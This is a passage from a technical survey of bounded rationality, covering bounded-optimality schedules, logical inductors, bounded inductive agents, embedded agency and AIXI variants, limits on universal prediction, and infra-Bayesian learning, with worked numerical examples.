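which is 3.995 times the deadline. The ratio is always below four, because the last program's deadline is less than twice the true one and all the earlier programs together take less time than the last. On a machine four times faster, the schedule therefore does at least as well as a program made for the true deadline.

Russell and Subramanian illustrate this with three rules, which give answers worth 0.2 after two seconds, 0.5 after five and 0.7 after seven. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first ten seconds. The best program runs the two-second rule and then the five-second rule. The doubling schedule has no rule that fits into one second, so it runs the two-second rule for the deadlines of two and four seconds, and the seven-second rule for the deadline of eight seconds.

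| Program and machine | Answer worth 0.2 ready | Better answer ready | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best program, original machine | After 2 s | 0.5 after 7 s | 0.25 |
| Doubling schedule, original machine | After 2 s | 0.7 after 11 s, too late | 0.16 |
| Doubling schedule, machine four times faster | After 0.5 s | 0.7 after 2.75 s | 0.55 |

The factor of four means that the agent needs a machine four times as fast. An agent that can't get one may lose part of its score instead, as in the second row.

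The schedule also doesn't determine when to stop. An agent can stop at the deadline if a signal announces it. But if each second of thinking reduces the value of the result, the right time to stop depends on the size of that reduction, so the designer has to specify a solution quality at which the program stops searching. Russell and Subramanian call this an aspiration level, Simon's term, but here someone has to calculate it in advance.

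### Who designs, and for which tasks?

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi consider bounded optimality the best of the standards proposed for artificial intelligence. But it shifts the work of optimising from the agent to the designer, who is also bounded. The best program is usually too hard to find, as are the best mental procedures for people, and Das notes that proving a program is the best may also be hard. Still, a designer does this work once for a program that may make millions of decisions, whereas an agent that optimised its own thinking would do it for every decision.

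The designer also has to assume a distribution of tasks, which can be hard to justify. In the example with three rules, running the five-second rule alone also averages 0.25, so it ties with the best sequence. If the deadline is always four seconds, the sequence scores 0.2 and the single rule scores 0. If it is always six seconds, the sequence still scores 0.2 but the single rule scores 0.5. Das recommends testing programs on problems that are as realistic as possible and using the best known program, meaning the one we would choose to make our own decisions in that domain. This is sensible, but it only compares the programs somebody has thought of and doesn't prove that any of them is optimal. Das adds that an agent with many tasks may have to do each one less well than a specialist would, so a test on one task can make a good design look bad.

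Learning can do part of the designer's work. Russell and Subramanian considered a learning algorithm that finds rules within $\epsilon$ of the best ones and estimates their quality to within $\epsilon_q$. With high probability, a program built from these rules falls short of the optimum by at most $\epsilon + 2\epsilon_q$, or 0.04 if the two errors are 0.02 and 0.01. The theorem assumes that tasks keep coming from the same distribution, and this may stop being true once the agent's actions affect which tasks it faces next. If the agent itself learns and its program is too small, there may be no stable best design, and the agent will have to keep rewriting its program.

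### How chess players and language models use their time

Chess players have to decide how long to think at every move, because time they use now won't be available later. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, compared players' thinking times with an estimate of what thinking was worth in each position. As *Science of Chess* explains, the researchers had the chess program Stockfish choose one move after a very shallow search and another after a deep one, then used the deep search to evaluate both. Further thought is worth a lot when the deep search avoids a trap that the shallow one misses, and nothing when both find the same move, as they probably will if the only sensible move is to recapture a queen.

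Players thought longer in positions where thinking was more valuable. They also thought longer when they had more time, and this effect was stronger where thinking was more valuable. The estimate of thinking's value measures what a computer gains from a deeper search, but a person may gain nothing if the trap is too deep to see. The pattern also doesn't show that players think for the best length of time. Showing that would require comparing the benefit of a little more thought with the value of the same seconds later in the game. Players could also behave this way without solving $F(P)$, by learning from experience which kinds of position deserve more thought.

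There is less evidence about how well language-model agents match effort to difficulty. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, argue that these agents often read far more than a simple task requires, such as by re-examining a whole website before changing two lines. They propose that an agent estimate what the task needs, try the smallest plan that could work, and expand it only if a check fails. In a simulation of 121 code edits, which tested policies rather than deployed agents, this method always succeeded. It took 85% less effort than gathering as much context as possible first, but only 16% less than a policy that already adapted how much it retrieved. Yin and Feng also found that GPT-4o, by then an old model, read more than it needed to when editing a real software library, though the excess was milder. They cite Ares, a 2026 method that sets the effort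 for each step separately and reportedly uses up to 52.7% fewer reasoning tokens with similar success.

Starting small and expanding after a failure resembles the doubling schedule, and the agent stops when the check passes. Code often comes with tests that can serve as the check. An agent judging whether an argument is sound usually has no such test, so it has to estimate when it has thought enough.

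## Giving probabilities to results not yet computed

An agent deciding whether to test a 500-digit number for primality needs a probability that the number is prime. The previous section used about 1 in 1,150 for a number chosen at random. But once the agent knows which number it has, standard probability theory allows only 0 or 1, because the rules of arithmetic determine the answer.

The statistician Leonard Savage raised this problem in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), using a bet on a remote digit of π. Suppose naming the digit correctly wins $10 and computing it costs $50. Guessing is better, but the theory requires people to act on every logical consequence of what they know, so they would have to spend the $50. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected, but could not prove, that allowing for it would lead to paradox.

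### Why the axioms require logical omniscience

If $A$ implies $B$, the laws of probability say that $P(A) \le P(B)$. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, apply this to the claim $\phi$ that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If $\phi$ is true, arithmetic alone proves it, so any statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. Therefore

$$P(1 + 1 = 2) \le P(\phi)$$

and an agent that is certain of the left side must be certain of $\phi$ too. If $\phi$ is false, the same argument makes the agent certain of its negation. A probability of 10% breaks the rules in both cases.

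The usual argument for the axioms is that an agent that violates them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose an agent will buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if $\phi$ is true. If the digit is a 7, the ticket pays in every logically possible world, so a bookmaker can buy one and gain a certain 90 cents. If the digit is something else, the bookmaker can sell the agent a ticket and keep the 10 cents. The bookmaker needs to know only the digit, so an agent must be logically omniscient to avoid all Dutch books.

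### Early answers

Programs that choose their own computations already broke these rules. I. J. Good called the estimates an agent holds before its calculations are finished "dynamic probabilities". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that these estimates can't obey the standard axioms, though many later models treat them as ordinary probabilities.

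The philosopher Ian Hacking replied to Savage that the difficulty is entirely general, not specific to π. He proposed a weaker kind of coherence, in which an agent's probabilities have to respect an implication only once the agent has established it. This permits a probability of 10% for $\phi$, but it also permits 99%, so it doesn't determine what the agent should believe before it has the proof.

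In 1983, Good suggested that the agent imagine a partner who knows the answer and reveals only part of what they know. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the agent can then be coherently uncertain about what the partner knows, but this uncertainty is about the partner instead of the answer. If the agent learns that the partner has computed this digit correctly, the axioms again require a probability of 0 or 1.

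Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane kept logical omniscience as the ideal and measured how far an agent falls short of it. A simple measure would be the agent's certain loss per $1 ticket. If the digit is not a 7, an agent that gives $\phi$ a probability of 10% loses 10 cents, and one that gives it 50% loses 50 cents. But if the digit is a 7, the sensible 10% loses 90 cents and a wild guess of 99% loses only 1 cent, so the measure favours a lucky guess. The agent also can't calculate its score without computing the digit.

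### A market in mathematical claims

Garrabrant and colleagues keep the Dutch book test but limit the bookmaker. They treat the agent's probability for a sentence on day $n$ as the price at which it will buy or sell a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true. A slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences. On day $n$, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

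A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. It can use all the prices so far, including that day's. It must run in time polynomial in $n$, and its orders must be a continuous function of the prices.

Nobody may yet know what a trader's shares are worth. The definition therefore considers every assignment of "true" and "false" to the sentences that fits the list so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Let $V_n(W)$ be the value of the trader's shares under the assignment $W$ on day $n$, less the money it has spent. The trader exploits the market if the set

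$$\{V_n(W) : n \ge 1,\; W \text{ consistent with the list on day } n\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. A market that no polynomial-time trader can exploit is a logical inductor.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and the theorem prover proves it on day 20. A trader who buys one share a day risks at most $10. After that, every share is worth $1 and each new one earns 50 cents, so the trader exploits the market.

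Traders can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the theorem prover shows that at least one of two sentences is true but can never determine which. If the sentences are priced at 20 and 30 cents, a trader who buys ten shares of each pays $5 for holdings worth at least $10. Each trader therefore needs to notice only one kind of inconsistency, and together the traders correct many kinds.

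### Building the market

The algorithm sets each day's prices in four steps:

1. List all polynomial-time traders, by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and stopping it when the time runs out. On day $n$, use the first $n$ traders.
2. Make copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Scale down each copy's trades so that it can't lose more than its budget under any assignment that is still possible.
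3. Combine the copies into one large trader, giving the copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ a weight of $2^{-k-b}$.
4. Find prices at which the combined trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars from that day's trades, whichever sentences are true.

The combined trader's total gain is therefore always below $1. If any trader could exploit the market, one of its budgeted copies could too. The other copies can never lose more than

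$$\sum_{k \ge 1}\sum_{b \ge 1} 2^{-k-b}\, b = 2$$

dollars in total. Even multiplied by a small weight, unlimited gains would eventually outweigh that loss and take the combined trader above $1, so no trader can exploit the market.

Step 4 works because orders change continuously with prices. A rule can raise the price of each share the combined trader wants to buy and lower the price of each share it wants to sell, while keeping every price between $0 and $1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this rule leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't profit from either trade. The algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds one close enough to those prices.

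### What the prices come to reflect

The proofs of most of the main theorems show that a trader could exploit the prices if they lacked some good property. For instance, every price converges, because if the price of a sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high, gaining at least 20 cents each time. In the limit, the prices obey all the laws of probability, with theorems at $1 and refutable sentences at $0.

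Prices also come to reflect patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes so long on input $n$ that the theorem prover confirms this only centuries after day $n$. The claim that the output on input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2 is still quick to write down. If the claim's price on day $n$ kept dropping below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect at least 5 cents and repeat. The day-$n$ price must therefore approach \$1 as $n$ grows, however long the proofs take. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

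For Savage's problem, let sentence $n$ say that a certain digit of π is a 7. The digit's position grows too fast with $n for anyone to compute the digit by day $n$. If the prices stayed at 8 cents, a trader could keep buying, holding one unresolved share at a time. About one share in ten would pay $1, for an average gain of 2 cents per share. At 12 cents, a trader could profit by selling. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, assuming that no polynomial-time method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out positions where 7s are more or less common than usual. Once the digit is known, the price moves to zero or $1.

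The calibration theorem says that among sentences priced near 80 cents, the share that are true settles at about 80% if it settles at all, but it may not. Suppose sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each group is entirely true or entirely false, depending on its own unpredictable digit of π. A price of 50 cents is reasonable for each sentence, but the share of true sentences so far is at least 90% at the end of each true group and at most 10% at the end of each false one. In such cases, the theorem guarantees only that the share keeps returning to the right level.

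A logical inductor also learns to trust its later beliefs. The probability it gives a claim today approaches the probability it expects to give that claim later, so it can't keep giving claims 30% while expecting to give them 60% next year. Roughly, if it learned that it would later be more than 95% sure of something, it would be at least 95% sure now.

Paradoxical sentences are an exception. Consider a sentence that is worth $1 if its own price on day $n$ is below 80 cents, because it is then true, and nothing otherwise. As $n$ grows, the price of such a sentence on day $n$ gets so close to 80 cents that no polynomial-time trader can profit by guessing which side it will fall on. The market would have no stable price if traders could use the discontinuous strategy of buying below 80 cents and selling otherwise.

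### What the guarantees leave out

All these theorems concern the long run. Changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether a market meets the criterion, so a logical inductor could price "1 + 1 = 2" at zero for its first million days.

No program can calculate in general how long one has to wait. Suppose a program could name, for every provable sentence and every level below $1, a day after which the price stays above that level. Then one could take any sentence and search for a proof while checking whether its price ever contradicts one of these predictions. If the sentence is provable, the search finds a proof. If it isn't, its price settles below $1 and eventually contradicts a prediction. This procedure would decide whether any sentence is provable, which no program can do.

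The algorithm is also far too slow to run. To check one list of prices for 60 sentences, it considers all $2^{60}$ ways of labeling them true or false, and it may have to check an enormous number of lists. Garrabrant and colleagues call it impractical and compare it to Solomonoff's theory of induction, an uncomputable ideal that has still influenced practical methods. *ARCHES* adds that the theory sets no upper limits on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimates of how much computation a task needs.

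Extra time doesn't remove all uncertainty either. If a statement about all numbers is true but the axioms can't prove it, its probability never reaches 1, even though the statement holds in every case checked. This is partly unavoidable, since no computable method can both become certain of all true generalisations and be coherent in the limit.

Savage's question also remains open. A logical inductor can learn to give the digit a probability of 10%, but it doesn't account for the $50 cost of computing the digit or select which sentences are worth thinking about.

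### From beliefs to choices

An agent could try to make decisions by maximising expected utility with a logical inductor's probabilities, but it would then need beliefs about what would happen if it chose options that it may already know it won't choose. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example in which knowing too much about oneself causes trouble. Option A gives a reward of 0.5. Option B gives a reward of 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this same problem, and nothing otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know its own choice, so it would know that the option it chose was worth less than the other.

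Oesterheld and colleagues therefore set a standard that uses only the rewards an agent actually receives. Regret, by contrast, requires the rewards of the alternatives too. In each round $t$ the agent picks an option, estimates its reward as $e_t$ and then receives $r_t$, both between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward $p_t$. The agent is a bounded rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions. First, it must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run:

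$$\limsup_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (e_t - r_t) \le 0$$

Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must have good reason to reject it. It has to follow the hypothesis's advice in some set of test rounds $M$, and the hypothesis must fall short of its promises by an unlimited total. In other words,

$$\sum_{t \in M,\; t \le T} (r_t - p_t) \to -\infty$$

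as $T$ runs through the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a sure 0.6 and a payment equal to a remote binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. One hypothesis recommends the sure amount and promises 0.6, and the agent receives that amount whenever it follows the recommendation. The agent can therefore reject this hypothesis only finitely often and must eventually estimate at least 0.6. Because the agent can't overestimate, it must also earn at least that much on average. If it can't predict the digits, it has to take the sure amount nearly every time. When the sure amount is 0.3, a hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.49 does better than promised, and the agent learns to choose the digit. In the example with options A and B, the agent learns to take A for the same reason it learns to take the 0.6.

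To build such an agent, Oesterheld and colleagues hold an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypothesis $i$ might also get an allowance of $1/(n i^2)$ in round $n$. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, which keeps the agent from overestimating in the long run. But each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit, so even an unsuccessful one can bid again. The agent needs only slightly more time per round than the hypotheses it considers, but in general it can't manage with the same amount.

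This is much closer to a usable design than a logical inductor, but the agent may likewise bet badly for a long time before it learns. The agent also aims only at the current round's reward. Two such agents can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but they can also settle close to any other pattern of play that gives each more than it can guarantee itself, so we can't predict what they will do from the criterion alone.

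### Estimates from incomplete arguments

An agent may want to estimate a single quantity without first learning from a long series of similar questions. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a habit of mathematicians, who treat two quantities as independent until they find a reason not to. (This is Eric Neyman, not Abraham Neyman, who studied players with limited memory.)

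Take the formula from the section on computing costs, $(x_1 \lor x_2 \lor x_3) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2 \lor x_3)$. Each clause holds for seven of the eight combinations of values. If the clauses were independent, the number of solutions would be

$$8 \times \tfrac{7}{8} \times \tfrac{7}{8} = 6.125$$

If someone then notices that the two clauses fail on different combinations, they can correct the estimate to $8 - 1 - 1 = 6$, the exact answer. For 60 variables and 250 clauses, presuming independence gives an estimate of about 3,660 solutions after one line of arithmetic, although a particular formula of that size may have none.

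*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists famous arguments of this kind, including one that Erdős and Ulam gave in 1971 for Fermat's last theorem, decades before anyone proved it. It reports little earlier work on the general rules such arguments should follow. Christiano and colleagues want a heuristic estimator, a procedure that estimates a quantity from a set of arguments about it and may change the estimate when given further arguments. Their main open problem was whether any such procedure could accept the arguments that seem valid without also accepting spurious ones.

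Checking that each argument is correct would not be enough, because someone could point out every dependence that raises the estimate and leave out those that lower it. One simple formalisation turned out to be inadequate, and in 2024 *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* still described finding a single framework for a large class of arguments as an open problem. For now, a designer can use the presumption of independence for a first estimate but has no general rule for deciding which corrections to trust.

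### What the ideal had hidden

An ideal agent is uncertain only about facts, because it has already worked out everything that follows from them. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine an agent that knows a computer's program but is unsure of its output. The agent may be unsure because an unseen coin toss determined the input, or because it knows the input but hasn't worked out what the program does with it. It has to look at the coin in the first case but only needs to think in the second. A probability of 50% doesn't show which would help, so it is useful to record the two kinds of uncertainty separately, as some statistical methods for Gaussian processes do.

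The ideal agent also never needs to discover that a new theory explains an old observation. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way Newton's theory couldn't explain, and the shift became strong evidence for general relativity once Einstein showed that the theory accounted for it. An ideal agent would have considered general relativity and derived its predictions from the start. A bounded agent has to think of the theory first, so it can have good reason to change its mind without any new observations. Garrabrant and colleagues leave it unclear how well logical inductors handle such cases.

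Finally, the ideal requires coherence at every moment, which an agent can't guarantee until it has finished its calculations. A logical inductor may give two incompatible sentences probabilities that add up to more than 1 on a given day, but polynomial-time traders can't profit without limit from such mistakes. One inconsistency is therefore weak evidence that a bounded agent is badly designed. Repeating the same kind of mistake after having had time to learn from it is stronger evidence.

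## Modelling a world larger than the agent

A logical inductor forms beliefs about sentences, but most agents also need a model of their surroundings. An agent inside the world can't hold a complete model of it, because the model would have to include the agent, the agent's model, and so on. Demski and Garrabrant divide the difficulties of embedded agents into four areas, which they regard as entangled parts of one problem:

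- *Decision theory* concerns agents whose own choice is one more fact about the world. If an agent already knows that it will take a five-dollar bill, it can't calculate what it would expect to get if it took the ten instead, because the usual formula then divides by a probability of zero.
- *Embedded world-models* concerns reasoning with a model small enough to fit inside the agent, when the truth isn't among its hypotheses and it can't work out all their consequences.
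- *Robust delegation* concerns how an agent can build a more capable successor, or improve itself, without losing its original goals.
- *Subsystem alignment* concerns conflicts between an agent's parts. A part created to earn money for a project might propose plans that earn more money but ruin the project.

The second area has a precise ideal to start from, so the seven steps for bounding an agent apply to it most directly.

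### AIXI

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an ideal agent that doesn't know which environment it is in. Each of its hypotheses is a program $q$ that reads the agent's actions and prints its percepts, meaning its observations and rewards. A program of $\ell(q)$ bits has the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. At step $k$, with $m$ as the last step, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k = \operatorname*{argmax}_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \,[r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\, =\, e_1 \ldots e_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

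where $e_i$ is the percept at step $i$, $r_i$ is the reward it contains, and $U$ is a universal machine that runs the programs. The last sum is the total weight of the programs that reproduce the history so far and then produce a particular imagined future. AIXI averages over these futures, assuming that it will choose the best action at every later step.

Suppose only two programs fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 13. The shorter one has eight times the weight. Action A earns 1 if the shorter program is right and nothing otherwise, while action B earns 0.5 if the shorter program is right and 5 if the longer one is. The weighted averages are 0.89 for A and 1 for B, so AIXI chooses B. If the longer program had 15 bits, the averages would be 0.97 and 0.64, and AIXI would choose A.

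If a forecast that gives probability $p$ to what happens has a loss of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, then AIXI's total loss never exceeds that of any computable predictor by more than the length of that predictor's program, however long the sequence. Demski and Garrabrant point out that AIXI can therefore predict well, by this standard, without assuming that the world is computable. But the existing proofs that AIXI acts well assume that the true environment is among those it considers.

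No program can compute AIXI's choices. To weight its hypotheses, AIXI must determine which programs reproduce the history. Some programs run for a very long time before printing the next percept and others never print it, and no general method can tell them apart. Because AIXI's hypotheses are all computable and AIXI is not, none of them matches a world that contains AIXI.

Another problem would remain even with more computing power. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) explains that AIXI treats its policy as something the environment can't overwrite. AIXI can consider a hypothesis in which a falling rock ends all its rewards, but not one in which someone rewires it to choose differently, because its formula assumes that it will maximise expected reward at every later step.

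### Making AIXI computable

AIXI$tl$, which Hutter presents in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps per action. These programs are complete policies rather than models of the environment. Each one proposes an action and estimates its own future reward, and AIXI$tl$ follows the program with the highest estimate. To prevent inflated estimates, it first discards every program that lacks a proof, within a set length, that its estimates are never too high. The auction in the previous section dealt with the same problem by charging each hypothesis the reward it predicted.

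AIXI$tl$ takes about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps to choose an action, according to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022). With $l = 100$, it has to run about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ programs for each action, which would take 40 trillion years on a machine that ran a billion of them per second. A hundred bits is only about 12 letters of ordinary text. AIXI$tl$ exceeds the time limit $t$ it sets for each program by a factor of $2^l$, so it isn't among the programs it considers.

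A speed prior keeps the long and slow programs but gives slow ones less weight. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed one in 2002, building on a measure by Leonid Levin. As Liu and Pass, in *On the Possibility of Basing Cryptography on EXP ≠ BPP*, define it, Levin's measure adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A simple speed prior therefore gives a program that takes $t(q)$ steps the weight

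$$\frac{2^{-\ell(q)}}{t(q)}$$

A 100-bit program that takes $2^{40}$ steps, about a trillion, then has the same weight as a 130-bit program that takes $2^{10}$, about a thousand. If weight depended only on length, the first would have about a billion times the weight of the second.

Dividing each program's weight by its running time makes the mixture computable to any chosen accuracy. The weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ add up to at most 1, so all the programs that take more than $T$ steps together contribute at most $1/T$, and the agent can ignore them if $T$ is large enough. But a history of 100 unpredictable bits has a probability of about $2^{-100}$ or less, so $T$ has to exceed $2^{100}$ before the approximation helps to predict the next bit. The prior also favours worlds that are quick to compute, which is a strange assumption for an agent much smaller than its world. But the penalty grows slowly.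 A world that takes $10^{30}$ steps to compute loses only as much weight as it would if its program were 100 bits longer.

Susumu Katayama's *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) makes AIXI computable by writing every hypothesis in a language whose programs always stop. This requires no fixed limit on program length, but the agent is still far too slow to use.

*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) presents an agent that gives up universality so that it can run on a real machine. The agent considers only hypotheses that predict each percept from a limited stretch of recent history, which it can average over quickly. It also samples possible futures instead of examining them all. The agent performed well in tests, and the theory describes the kinds of environment that suit it. Knowing where an agent should work may be more useful to a designer than a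 guarantee for all computable worlds, which no machine could meet.

All these versions still leave the agent outside the world. Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI defines rational behaviour through an agent much larger than its environment, and making AIXI computable doesn't change that. They don't object to ideals that nobody can run, since a theory can explain agents without being a practical program.

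### Putting the agent into its own hypotheses

An obvious remedy is to treat the agent's actions as more data to predict. Wyeth and Hutter studied a version called joint AIXI, whose hypotheses generate both actions and percepts. They found that it can fail even in a trivial environment where every percept copies the preceding action. For some uncomputable sequences of actions, the probability it gives to the correct percept does not converge to 1. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence. If the agent rescales its probabilities at every step so that they add up to 1, it eventually learns any deterministic environment.

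Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, also have the agent predict its own actions. The agent's hypotheses are whole universes that contain it, so what it learns about itself can be evidence about the rest of the world. For instance, an agent that knows other copies of itself exist can use its own behaviour to predict theirs. The paper uses an idealised oracle to ensure that the true universe is among the hypotheses, so the agent's computing power remains unlimited.

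Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest in 2012 with their most extreme model, in which the agent is a group of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. The universe can overwrite those bits like any others. But Demski and Garrabrant note that a superintelligent designer outside the universe has to select the agent. As with bounded optimality, the designer does the optimising, but this designer has no limits. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the model is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

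### How fast can a general predictor be?

A predictor can be both fast and universal only if one-way functions do not exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. Multiplying two large primes is the standard candidate, though nobody has proved that any one-way function exists. Russell Impagliazzo and Levin suggested in 1990 that fast universal prediction is possible if there are none, but left out the details. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023) proved this and its converse in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*.

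Their predictor works roughly like this:

1. Imagine feeding random bits to a universal machine as its program, with a time limit.
2. Pick at random one of the programs that would have printed the observed sequence.
3. Run it a little further and use what it prints next as the prediction.

Step 2 means working backwards from an output to an input that could have produced it, which is possible in polynomial time for typical outputs if there are no one-way functions. The method doesn't need to know the true source. If an $s$-bit program generates the sequence, a random program begins with those bits with probability $2^{-s}$, so the forecasts cost only about $s$ extra bits in total. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the true probabilities at all but a fraction $\delta$ of positions, the predictor needs a sequence of length proportional to

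$$\frac{s}{\varepsilon^2 \delta}$$

With $s = 1{,}000$ and both errors at 0.1, that is about a million symbols, ignoring the constant.

If one-way functions exist, we can use one to build a pseudorandom generator like the one in the section on learning theory. No polynomial-time predictor does much better than chance on the generator's output, even though a short program and a short seed produce all of it.

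*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) lists five progressively weaker learning goals, from universal prediction down to doing slightly better than chance on average, and explains that secure cryptography rules out all five. This is consistent with the success of machine learning, because the goals require a learner to handle every rule that a polynomial-size circuit can compute, and nobody has shown that practical systems can do that. The 3-SAT algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in October 2026 don't rule out one-way functions, because they take more than polynomial time.

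A designer can still use a weaker standard of comparison, as regret analysis does. In *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) constructed a family of polynomial-time predictors without relying on any unproven conjecture. If some polynomial-time algorithm can predict the bits from a source to any fixed accuracy, so can a member of this family. The designer has to choose a large enough exponent for the running time, and the resulting predictor may be too slow to use.

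If cryptography is secure, any feasible predictor will fail in some worlds that have short descriptions. These worlds can be ordinary, since any world where people encrypt their messages contains sequences it can't predict. An embedded agent should therefore expect to meet processes that none of its usable hypotheses describes.

### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel introduced in 2020, is a theory of learning and choice for agents in this position. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk research, Kosoy described it as a framework for reinforcement learning when the truth is not among the agent's hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a set $\Psi$ of probability distributions instead of a single one. If two distributions are in the set, so is every mixture of them. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025)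 defines the expected value of a reward $f$ as the worst one in the set:

$$\mathbb{E}_\Psi[f] = \min_{\mu \in \Psi} \mathbb{E}_\mu[f]$$

Suppose every second bit of a sequence repeats the one before, and the other bits come from a process too complex for the agent to model. The agent earns 1 for a correct prediction, nothing for a wrong one and 0.6 for declining to predict. Its hypothesis can be the set of all distributions that obey the repetition rule. The agent predicts each repeated bit correctly and earns 1. For the other bits, always guessing the same value could earn nothing and tossing a coin earns 0.5 on average, so the agent declines and earns 0.6. It therefore averages 0.8 per bit, whatever process produces the other bits.

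A Bayesian agent must assign each difficult bit a definite probability. Like the coin agent in the section on statistics, it may become almost certain of something false. If it then guesses those bits confidently and is always wrong about them, its average falls to 0.5.

An infra-Bayesian agent can also learn which of many such hypotheses are true. According to *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, an agent with low regret on all of them earns at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. In the example, if each difficult bit also has at least a 70% chance of being a 1, the guarantee rises from 0.8 to 0.85.

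Revising a set of distributions after new evidence is harder than it looks. Suppose an agent has two hypotheses about a machine with a warning light. If the light comes on, the agent can take a safe action worth 0.3 or a risky action.

| | Account 1 | Account 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the light comes on | 90% | 1% |
| Value of the risky action if it does | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reward if the light stays off | 0 | 1 |

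Before seeing the light, the agent finds that planning to take the risk earns at least 0.45 on average, while planning to play safe guarantees only 0.27. If the agent updates each account separately by Bayes' rule when the light comes on, the worst case for the risky action becomes 0, so it abandons its plan and switches to the safe action. The infra-Bayesian rule avoids this by also recording how probable the light was under each account and what the agent would have earned if the light had stayed off. Account 2 then hardly affects the choice, because the light had only a 1% chance under that account. The agent keeps to its plan, but has to keep track of rewards in situations that never occurred.

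Critics distrust choosing by the worst case because nobody plans on having a stroke in the next few seconds, though that is the worst case. Defenders reply that the agent also has a prior over its hypotheses, and one of these can put a low upper limit on the chance of a stroke. If the evidence supports that hypothesis, the agent plans as though a stroke is unlikely. It assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn.

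That answers the example, but critics also point out that an agent that hasn't thought of every possibility doesn't know the worst case either. The guarantee holds only for hypotheses that are true. A looser hypothesis is more likely to be true but gives a weaker guarantee, and one that allows anything guarantees almost nothing. So the designer still has to find hypotheses that are both true and informative, but can now leave out whatever is too complex to describe.

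*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an advantage in worst-case performance, which is what the theory optimises. The average reward an agent gives up for this protection matters just as much to a designer. The basic theory still treats actions as inputs from outside the world, but Kosoy has proposed an extension, infra-Bayesian physicalism, for agents that are part of the world.

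### Reusing earlier work

An embedded agent has too little computing power to reason about the world from scratch every time it acts. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) proposes a theory of agents that have limited work budgets and can save the results of earlier computation. The theory separates the length of a description from the work needed to use it. A short program may need an enormous number of steps to produce its output, but an agent that has saved some of the intermediate results can produce it quickly. For example, a chess program with a table of solved endgames can look up a position instead of searching it again.

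Suppose such a table takes 10,000 units of work to build and reduces the work per position from 50 units to 1. It saves 49 units per position, so after 205 positions it has saved more work than it took to build. If keeping the table intact takes 5 units per position, this takes 228 positions. AIXI's formula doesn't include the decision of whether to build the table, because it assumes that computation takes no work and that nothing can damage AIXI's memory.

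Sunehag compares systems by their "grasp", meaning the performance they can reach at each work budget when they receive the same amount of outside information. A system with poor grasp may still succeed by doing far more work, which Sunehag calls "grind". The comparison depends on what the modeller counts as part of the system. For example, consulting an endgame table uses the agent's own knowledge if the table is part of the agent, but otherwise the table's contents count as outside information.

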